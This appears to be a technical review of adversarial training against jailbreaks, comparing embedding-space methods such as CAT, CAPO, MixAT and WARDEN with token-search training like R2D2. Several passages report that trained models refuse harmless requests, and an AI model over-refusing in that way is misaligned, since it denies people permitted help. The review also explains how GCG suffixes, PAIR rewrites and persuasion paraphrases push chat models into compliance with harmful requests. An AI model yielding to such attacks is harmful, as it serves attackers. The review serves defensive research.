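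Wang and colleagues used the savings to train much larger models on much more data. Their largest, ViT-g, has a billion parameters. They trained it on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, or 36 patches each, followed by about 45 million at higher resolutions. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model. Training ViT-g took about 12 times as much compute as training the previous best model, and they estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken 20 times more compute than ViT-g did.

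Their experiments also suggest that larger models did so poorly in Wu and colleagues' survey because they had too little training data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, ViT-H was 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L, although it took more than three times the compute. On a version of ImageNet with 13 million images, its lead grew to 2.2 points.

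## Attacking embeddings instead of words in language models

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker who wants real text has to search for it, and that search is far too slow to run from scratch for every training example. The main workaround is to use PGD to perturb the words' embeddings instead of the words themselves.

### How an attacker searches for words

A typical attack on a chat model starts with a harmful request x and a target t, the opening words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is". The attacker looks for a suffix s that makes the target likely:

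min over s of −log f(t | x, s)

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the target, given the request and the suffix. A short target is enough because a model that starts to comply usually continues, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*.

The standard search method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Each step uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, builds 512 candidate suffixes from them, runs the model on every candidate and keeps the best one. GCG has to test the candidates because the gradient describes only tiny changes to an embedding, and the replacement token's embedding may be far from the original token's. One step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, so a full attack of 500 steps takes about 257,000 passes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that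 one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

The results below also include two other text attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, using the target model's replies as feedback. Both produce whole prompts, whereas GCG produces suffixes that usually look like gibberish.

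An embedding-space attack looks up the vector for each token in the prompt and adds a perturbation to it. Schwinn and colleagues adjusted all the vectors at once with signed gradient steps, and made Llama 2, an open chat model, produce target answers with orders of magnitude less computation than a token search. Users can't type the perturbed vectors into a chat window, but developers can use them in training because they have direct access to the model.

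### FreeLB and SMART

Researchers first applied embedding attacks to encoder models such as BERT, which classify or score text instead of writing it. Most of them wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs rather than stop attackers, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) did in *FreeLB*. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy for image classifiers, but it often raised it for text.

FreeLB (free large-batch training) makes use of the weight gradients that PGD training discards. Free adversarial training uses them too, but it updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation was computed for weights that have since changed. FreeLB keeps the weights fixed for K steps and adds up the gradients:

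g ← g + (1/K) · ∇_θ L(θ, X + δ, y)

δ ← Π( δ + α · ∇_δ L / ‖∇_δ L‖ )

X is the matrix of word embeddings, and Π keeps the norm of the whole perturbation within ε. After K steps, the optimiser updates the weights once with g. With K = 3, the model trains on the embeddings with a random initial perturbation, then with the perturbation after one attack step and after two. The update is the same as one from a batch three times larger, with three perturbed copies of each sentence.

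FreeLB takes K passes per update, whereas PGD-K training takes K + 1. At K = 3 it saves a quarter of the passes but, despite its name, still takes three times as many as ordinary training. Its main benefit is that it gets more training signal from the same attack. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a language-processing contest, dropped FreeLB when moving to a larger encoder because it took too much compute. A consistency penalty that needed less compute had given the same score on the smaller encoder.

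FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The larger RoBERTa model gained less, from 88.5 to 88.8. Part of the benefit depends on having dropout zero the same randomly chosen values in all K attack steps. If those values change between steps, each step attacks a slightly different network. Keeping them fixed raised RoBERTa's score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, from 69.3 to 71.1.

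Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with YOPO, which takes extra attack steps through the first layer only. They point out that if the first layer is linear, the extra steps amount to one larger step, which may explain why the steps helped so little in the image experiments. On three GLUE tasks, FreeLB beat YOPO by about one point, but the gap seemed to shrink when YOPO used a larger step size.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness by using PGD with 2,000 steps to search for the largest rise in loss within a small distance of each sentence's embeddings. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00061 for the ordinary model, 0.0128 for the PGD-trained one and 0.00014 for FreeLB. This test measures robustness only to embedding attacks. Such an attacker would be strictly stronger than one who edits text, as Zhu and colleagues claim, only if the allowed distance were large enough to reach the embeddings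 of other words and the text attacker could not add words.

SMART, from Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), adds a smoothness penalty to the training loss instead:

λ · max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of [ KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is large when a small change to the embeddings x changes the model's output f. Like TRADES for images, it compares the outputs before and after the change, so it needs no label. SMART approximates the maximum with only one gradient step, and a second penalty keeps each update from changing the model's outputs too much. SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, but by only about a point on MNLI, which has far more training data. This suggests that SMART mostly reduces overfitting.

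### R2D2: a pool of attack prompts

Chat models need a different objective because they have no single correct label to defend. Mazeika and colleagues proposed one in R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains on actual GCG suffixes. They describe it alongside HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours that many later papers use.

R2D2 made 500 updates with 8 attacked prompts each. Running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 attacks, at 20 minutes each, would take over 1,300 hours on one A100. R2D2 avoids this by keeping a pool of 180 prompts with suffixes. At each update it draws 8 of them at random, improves each suffix with 5 GCG steps against the current model, trains on the results and returns them to the pool. Like ATTA's stored perturbations, the suffixes get stronger over many visits. A prompt that stays in the pool for the whole run is drawn about 22 times and gets about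 110 GCG steps. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool so that the suffixes don't all become alike.

Training combines three losses:

away loss: −log( 1 − f(t | x) )

toward loss: −log f(refusal | x)

utility loss: −log f(answer | ordinary request)

The away loss makes the harmful target less likely after the attacked prompt x, and the toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely. A model could minimise both by refusing everything, so the utility loss trains it on ordinary conversations too.

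R2D2 training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours. Three versions of GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time on average, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. On MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of 10, the model scored 6.0, and a comparable model without adversarial training scored 6.5.

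### CAT: the same losses with an embedding attack

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept most of this objective but replaced the search. Fu and Wang (2026) explain in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* that the two methods share a min-max structure but allow different perturbations. R2D2 searches for the worst suffix, while CAT (continuous adversarial training) searches for the worst shift in the embeddings of the original prompt.

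CAT gives each token its own budget. If the prompt has n tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the attack may change them to

e₁ + δ₁, …, eₙ + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

CAT lets each token's embedding move anywhere within a ball of radius ε, measured by the ℓ₂ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The total allowed movement therefore grows with the number of tokens in the prompt, and for 25 tokens the combined perturbation can have a length of up to 5ε. FreeLB instead sets one limit for the whole sentence.

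Xhonneux and colleagues limit how far the attack can move an embedding to a fraction ε of the model's average embedding length, using 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, about 28 times the 0.05 limit. If unrelated words have roughly perpendicular embeddings, the attack never comes close to turning one into another. It isn't obvious that such training would help against real prompts. The next section discusses whether it does.

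An attack on an image classifier usually just raises the loss on the correct label. That would be a weak attack on a chat model, because most ways of not giving the standard refusal are harmless. CAT's attack is therefore targeted. It pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer y_harm:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇_δ log f(y_harm | x + δ)) )

After ten of these steps, CAT computes its losses on the perturbed prompt and updates the weights to minimise their sum:

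−½ log f(y_safe | x + δ) + ½ log f(y_harm | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

The terms are again a toward loss, an away loss and a utility loss. The safe answer y_safe is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and its answer. The toward and away losses use the same perturbation. A second attack that made the refusal less likely might strengthen the toward loss, but would take more computation, and Xhonneux and colleagues left it for future work.

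CAT and R2D2 use different away losses. If p is the probability of the harmful answer, R2D2's loss is −log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so it has little effect once the answer is unlikely. CAT's loss is log p, whose slope is always 1, so it keeps pushing the probability down however unlikely the answer becomes. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's loss with embedding attacks and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. But their own loss tended to dominate training and produce models that refused harmless requests. They therefore clamp the away loss at a minimum of −5 and the toward loss at a minimum of 0.5. If the losses are averages per token, as is usual, these cutoffs correspond to an average token probability of about 0.7% for the harmful answer and 61% for the refusal.

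Seven-eighths of each batch is utility data from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. To save memory, CAT trains only small matrices added to the model's layers and stores the original weights at four-bit precision. These memory savings are separate from the savings from attacking embeddings instead of words.

### CAPO: training without utility data

CAT depends on its utility data to keep the model from refusing everything, and fine-tuning on that data can change the model in unrelated ways. CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) avoids this by using the original model as the reference for normal behaviour. It adapts IPO, a method for training a model to prefer one answer to another, and minimises

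( h − 1/(2β) )²

h = log [ f(y_safe | x + δ) / f₀(y_safe | x) ] − log [ f(y_harm | x + δ) / f₀(y_harm | x) ]

f is the model in training and f₀ is the original. The quantity h measures how much more the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did without an attack. The loss is smallest when h equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, that is a margin of 2, which means the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are e² ≈ 7.4 times the original odds.

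CAT's losses reward any further move towards refusal until a cutoff stops them. CAPO's loss has a built-in target and rises again if training overshoots it. This keeps the model close to the original and removes the need for utility data. It also lets β control the trade-off between safety and usefulness. When Xhonneux and colleagues raised β from about 0 to 0.5 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, its score on the MMLU knowledge test rose from about 25% (random guessing on four-option questions) to 38%. Over the same range, the loss that GCG could reach fell from 6.1 to 0.8, which means the attack became much easier.

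The original model receives only the unperturbed prompt. Perturbing its input as well made training unstable, perhaps because its normal probabilities make it a good reference. Using the unperturbed prompt also saves computation, because a developer could calculate the f₀ terms once before training.

### What embedding attacks save

Xhonneux and colleagues count forward and backward passes separately, so one gradient step counts as two passes here. These are their figures for R2D2, CAT and CAPO, with the number of attacked examples taken from their calculation of the totals:

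| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Examples attacked per batch | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

To attack one example, R2D2 runs five GCG steps, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570 passes. CAT attacks embeddings instead and uses 20 passes, ten forward and ten backward. R2D2 therefore needs 128.5 times as many passes. A backward pass can take up to twice as much compute as a forward pass, and a larger share of CAT's passes are backward, so the ratio in compute could be as low as 86.

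The difference in measured time is similar. R2D2 took 1,567.8 seconds for a batch of 256, or 6.1 seconds per example. CAT took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 64, or 0.05 seconds per example, about 122 times faster. Both methods attack one-eighth of their batch, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the timings are probably rough, because CAPO's time per update is the same as CAT's even though CAPO attacks eight times as many examples.

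The best-known figure from the paper is that continuous training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2. This is the ratio between the total passes for R2D2 and CAPO. With CAT's total, the ratio would be 708. CAT's total doesn't follow from the batch size and pass count, since 20 passes for each of 64 examples over 780 updates would be 998,400. The difference arises because CAT attacks only 8 examples per batch:

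2 × (54 + 2 × 8 + 8 × 10) × 780 = 234,000

The 54 is the number of utility examples. It should be 56, but this barely changes the total. The 2 × 8 covers the toward and away losses, and the 8 × 10 covers the attack.

R2D2's total is less well supported. It is based on 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, settings that Xhonneux and colleagues took from the code's documentation. But Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 prompts each, a sixteenth as many attacks. With their settings, R2D2's attacks take about 10.3 million passes, or 19 times CAPO's total.

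Timings of complete runs also show a smaller gap. *MixAT* (2025), which combines embedding attacks with paraphrased prompts, reports that retraining Zephyr with CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100s, or 13.3 A100-hours. That is about a tenth of R2D2's 128. The runs differ in other ways, since R2D2 started from a model that hadn't yet been trained to chat and CAT trained far fewer parameters.

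The roughly hundredfold saving per attacked example is therefore well supported, but the saving over a whole run depends on how many examples each method attacks. In the same paper, adding 100-step GCG attacks to a tenth of the training examples raised *MixAT*'s training time on one graphics card from about 2 hours to 16, so token search took up most of the training time.

Because the attack takes so little compute, the rest of training can make up a substantial share of the total. The attack accounts for 83% of CAPO's passes but only 53% of CAT's, so CAT takes about twice as many passes as the same fine-tuning would without an attack.

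### Robustness to text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
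| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

This table labels Zephyr's trained model CAPO, but the paper lists Zephyr only among the models trained with CAT, so the label is probably a mistake. R2D2's rate under PAIR is 40% in the text and 60% in the table, both well above CAT's 10%. R2D2 did slightly better than CAT against GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained on.

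CAT blocked most GCG and AutoDAN attacks on every model, although its training included no suffixes or jailbreak prompts. Its results against PAIR were more mixed, with no effect on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-mini, but a fourth, which puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request, still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

With 40 requests, each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, and even a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

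The models lost some ability. Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 60.3% to 56.7% and its MT-Bench score from 7.28 to 5.51, close to R2D2's 5.74. Some of the models also refused harmless requests, which a later section covers.

Later retraining gave less even results. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, trained three of the models again with the public code. They tested each with 40 requests in four ways: asked directly, with human-written jailbreaks, with AutoDAN and with GCG. These are the average success rates:

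| Model | No adversarial training | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 0% |

CAT again worked well on Zephyr and Mistral. On Llama 2 it did almost nothing, and GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time with or without it. Even against the public CAT version of Llama 2, GCG succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 5% in the original paper. CAPO was much weaker than CAT on two models and perfect on the third. Xhonneux and colleagues had published CAPO settings only for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, so poorly chosen settings may explain the weak results. But a method this sensitive to its settings needs extra training runs to find good ones.

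Zhang and colleagues' remedy, WARDEN, changes how training averages the losses but keeps the same attack. It weights each example in proportion to exp(L/T), where L is the example's loss and T is a number that WARDEN can recompute for every batch. At T = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1, so training concentrates on the prompts for which the attack still works. WARDEN adds very little computation, and it lowered CAPO's average on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%.

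### Training without the attack, and with one step

To test whether fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests makes it more robust even without an attack, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss and no perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request out of 40 in each case. Training with perturbations lowered the rate by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-mini, so the robustness comes from the perturbations.

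They also tried cutting the attack from ten steps to one, with a step size equal to ε, as in FGSM. In their count, CAPO uses ten attack steps and two loss computations per example, so a single-step attack reduces the total from twelve to three and cuts training compute to about a quarter. For CAT, which attacks few of its examples, the same change would only halve the compute.

| Gemma 2B, change from the original model | Ten steps | One step |
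|---|---|---|
| GCG success rate | −52.5 points | −62.5 points |
| MMLU | −1.4 points | −2.5 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | −2.6 points | −4.6 points |

One-step training made the model at least as robust as ten-step training did, but reduced its general ability slightly more. There was no sign of catastrophic overfitting, which would probably have made the model fail against GCG. But the experiment tested only one small model against one attack, and Xhonneux and colleagues call it preliminary. They didn't report how the one-step model performed against a ten-step embedding attack, which would be the most direct check for catastrophic overfitting.

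Single-step embedding attacks are also used to train models that score text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) train search models and reward models (which grade a chat model's answers during its training) on the sum of the clean loss and the loss after one attack step. This takes about three times as many passes as ordinary training, the same as FreeLB with K = 3. They found that this training, like FreeLB, could also make models better at their ordinary task.

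## Whether robustness to embedding attacks carries over to real prompts

Training a chat model on embedding attacks is worthwhile only if the model also resists attacks made of real words. In experiments so far, this robustness carries over well to adversarial suffixes but unreliably to harmful requests that an attacker has rewritten.

### The argument for carry-over

CAT and CAPO train only on shifts of up to ε in each token's embedding, and real attacks go far beyond that limit. A suffix adds tokens to the prompt, and a rewritten request may share hardly any tokens with the original. Robustness within the limit therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to real prompts.

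Robustness to embedding attacks could still carry over to real prompts if training makes the model resist embedding shifts, those shifts exploit the same weaknesses as real jailbreaks, and the model recognises a harmful request in a new wording.

There is good evidence that adversarial training makes models resist small shifts in embeddings. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked embeddings with the same ε as in training, the trained models resisted better than the originals. With no limit on the shift, the attack broke every model. This shows that training had not simply made the gradients useless for finding attacks, and that every model has embeddings outside the limit that break it. Robustness to real prompts therefore depends on whether an attacker can find real text that does the same.

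### The 0.99 correlation

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether embedding attacks and text attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They trained several versions of Gemma 2B with CAPO at different settings, then compared each model's loss under an embedding attack with its loss under GCG, the suffix search. The two losses had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They concluded that embedding attacks could be a reliable proxy for attacks on text, and that robustness tests would then require much less computation.

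The p-value suggests that the plot contains only four models. With four points from uncorrelated normal data, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the p-value is 1 − |r|. A p-value of 0.0075 then gives r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. The same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.001 with five points and less than 0.0001 with seven. The paper doesn't give the number of models for this comparison, although a companion plot of GCG loss against general knowledge used seven. With four points, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to almost 1.

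The choice of models is a bigger problem than their number. They all came from the same base model and training method, so the correlation mostly shows that stronger CAPO training raises both losses. GCG is also the text attack most like an embedding attack, since it follows gradients towards a fixed target answer. Some models in the companion plot were robust but useless. A model that can't answer anything resists both attacks, and one such model among four could produce a high correlation by itself.

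### Suffixes and rewritten prompts

CAT also protects against some attacks that are quite unlike embedding shifts. It lowered the success rate of the attack with 64 compliant answers from 85% to 0% on Phi-3-mini and from 100% to 0% on Mistral 7B. On Phi-3-mini, it also lowered the success rate of a "simple adaptive" attack, which combines a hand-tuned prompt with a search, from 100% to 0%.

Rewriting is harder to defend against. In the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT gave Phi-3-mini no protection against PAIR's rewritten requests and Mistral very little. *MixAT* reports a similar pattern for CAT on newer and larger models:

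| Model | GCG, original | GCG, after CAT | PAIR, original | PAIR, after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.0% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.0% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% |

CAT stopped most suffixes on all four models, but on Llama 3 it did nothing against PAIR.

Individual PAIR results are unreliable, however. Three runs of the attack on the same public CAT version of Zephyr, with 40 requests each, succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. On a larger set of 240 requests, PAIR succeeded 20.8% of the time, and PAP, which paraphrases requests using 40 persuasion strategies, succeeded 38.3% of the time. The weakness therefore isn't just due to the small sample.

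Fu and Wang got better results from CAT. PAIR's average success rate over five attempts fell from 64.4% to 7.8% on Vicuna 7B and from 56.0% to 12.2% on a later version of Mistral. Both models also became much less useful. Before CAT, a judge preferred Mistral's answers to an older reference model's 91% of the time, but afterward it did so only 16% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B stayed more useful, with the judge's preference for its answers falling from 91% to 77%, and PAIR's success rate on it still dropped from 46.2% to 15.2%. CAT can therefore protect against rewritten prompts, but not reliably.

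The training data may be part of the reason. HarmBench's harmful requests are mostly commands such as "Give instructions", and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that trained models sometimes refused a command but answered the same request phrased as a polite question. To measure this, they rewrote the test requests politely. CAT lowered the success rate of these polite requests from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral and from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr. CAT therefore still helped when the tone changed, but PAIR can change a prompt much more than that.

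### Short suffixes against long ones

Training on a weak attack sometimes protects against a stronger one of the same kind. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) show that training on short adversarial suffixes helps models resist longer ones. They trained on real GCG suffixes instead of embedding shifts, but later work on CAT builds on their theory.

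The theory uses in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), with yᵢ = w·xᵢ for a hidden vector w that differs between prompts. The model, a single attention layer without the softmax, has to predict w·x for a new input x. The attacker adds M more examples, which represent the tokens of a suffix, and shifts each added input by up to a fixed distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

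Fu and colleagues prove that a model trained against suffixes of length M_train has an error under suffixes of length M_test of at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the length of x. The last term stays constant if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. If attackers make their suffixes four times longer, training needs suffixes only twice as long.

The squared error grows with M² because the prediction error that M shifted examples can cause grows in proportion to M. Training shrinks the weights roughly in proportion to 1/M_train², which divides the squared error by about M_train⁴.

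Smaller weights make the model less sensitive to its whole prompt, including the clean examples. A model could ignore the examples and always predict zero, which is equivalent to a chat model refusing every request. Its error would be of order d, the same order as the first term of the bound. We therefore can't tell from the bound whether a model resists attacks or has stopped using its prompt.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five real chat models, which they trained with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate correlated with √M_test / M_train on all five, with coefficients above 0.7. This is better evidence for the general trend than for the square root, because any measure that rises with attack length and falls with training length would probably correlate too. For four other suffix attacks, the correlation ranged from strong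 to absent, in some cases because training had already reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero.

Training with 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. It took 12 to 14 hours, about a third less than the 18 to 20 hours needed with 50-token suffixes.

Training with longer suffixes gave no extra protection against PAIR, an attack that rewrites the prompt. PAIR succeeded 84% of the time on the original Vicuna, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. The square-root rule gives the amount of suffix training needed to stop suffix attacks, and doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt.

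### A theory of embedding attacks

Fu and Wang extend this theory to CAT by adding an embedding matrix W, which turns each input x into Wx. In training, the attacker shifts embeddings by up to ε. In testing, the attacker instead shifts the inputs themselves by up to ρ, in the last M of the N examples. The setup therefore includes the mismatch between training and real attacks. The error under attack is at most

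O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The singular values σᵢ of W are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε grows, which is the paper's explanation of why training with embedding attacks can protect against attacks on the input.

The bound also favours singular values of similar size. Suppose W has two, and ε = 1. If they are 3 and 1, the fraction is (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41. If both are 2, it is (16 + 16)/(16 + 1), or about 1.9, although the average stretch is the same. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss:

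β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σ̄ is their mean and β sets the strength of the penalty. ER-CAT added 87 to 203 seconds to training runs of 6 to 16 minutes, an increase of 9% to 36%.

The results on six chat models were mixed:

| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
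| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The win rate is how often the judge preferred the model's answers to the reference model's. ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral more useful but slightly less robust. It made Llama 2 more robust with little loss of usefulness, but Llama 3.1 became much less useful and hardly any more robust.

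The penalty may not have caused these differences. Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight would by itself tend to make a model more useful and less robust. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 also had no consistent effect. They suggest that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients cancelled out the change.

Both theories leave out most of what matters when an attacker rewrites a prompt. The models have one linear attention layer and predict a number, so they cannot refuse, and any large error counts as a successful attack. The attacker can shift examples only by limited distances and leaves the earlier part of the prompt unchanged, whereas PAIR can replace the whole request. The proofs also minimise an upper bound on the training loss instead of the loss itself. In Fu and Wang's solution, as in the earlier theory, a very large ε pushes every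 prediction towards zero if W stays fixed. Their analysis shows that robustness can carry over in a simple model, but not which real attacks a chat model will resist.

### MixAT: embedding attacks on paraphrased requests

MixAT changes where the embedding attack starts. For half of the training batches, it first replaces each harmful request with a PAP paraphrase, then searches for the worst embedding shift around that paraphrase. The other batches use the original requests, as in CAT. The losses are the same.

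*MixAT* also introduces a stricter score, which counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds. The attacks include GCG, PAIR, PAP, AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks and TAP, a tree search over rewritten prompts.

| Model | Original | CAT | MixAT | MixAT with some GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
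| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | – |

PAP's low success rates against MixAT are unsurprising, because MixAT trains on PAP paraphrases. But training included neither PAIR nor TAP, and each succeeded at most 7.5% of the time on all four models. Most of the remaining successes came from GCG.

Experiments on Zephyr show that both parts of the method are necessary:

| Training prompts | Embedding attack | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack |
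|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | yes | 12.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Paraphrases | no | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | yes | 2.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Half of each | yes | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Half of each | only on original requests | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |

Adding an embedding attack to training on paraphrased requests lowered GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%, even though the training data contained no suffixes. This is stronger evidence than the 0.99 correlation that robustness carries over to real prompts, because the kind of training prompt stayed the same and only the embedding attack was added. But the embedding attack protected against rewritten requests far better when training also included them.

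The embedding attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. Generating all of MixAT's training attacks in advance against the original model roughly doubled the at-least-one success rate, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. A developer therefore can't save computation by preparing all the attacks once without losing robustness.

MixAT requires modest extra resources. Generating the paraphrases cost less than a dollar per run, and each update on two A100 graphics cards took 48 seconds, compared with 32 for CAT. MixAT still trained Zephyr in less time, 4 hours against 6 hours and 40 minutes, because it made only 300 updates and CAT made 760. The shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness, since the 75% in the first row of the table is for CAT on the same short schedule. Adding GCG suffixes improves robustness further but takes about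 eight times as long to train.

Both methods normally train and test with four-bit weights to reduce memory use, which also seems to have affected the results. Without this compression, the at-least-one success rate on Zephyr rose from 67.5% to 90% for CAT and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT.

### WARDEN: more weight on the hard examples

WARDEN minimises the worst average loss that reweighting the examples could produce, with a limit on how far the weights may move from equal. This gives an example with loss L a weight proportional to exp(L/T), where the limit determines T. In a batch with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hardest example gets 29% of the weight at T = 10 and 71% at T = 1.

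WARDEN's benefit depends heavily on how T is set. On Mistral 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% when T was recomputed for every batch. The rate was 36.9% when the model learned T during training, and 53.6% with one fixed value of T, which is worse than without reweighting. Allowing the weights to move too far from equal also made the model less robust, probably because training then depended on a few examples.

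The gains were smaller for methods that already worked well. The average attack success rate fell from 10.6% to 6.5% with CAT on Llama 2, and from 3.1% to 1.3% with MixAT on Llama 3.

Some of the robustness came from refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On Zephyr, recomputing T lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

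These results provide little evidence on whether robustness carries over to rewritten prompts, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test PAIR, TAP or PAP. They also acknowledge that reweighting can't guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training. Reweighting can't add rewritten requests to a training set that has none.

### Closing the distribution gap

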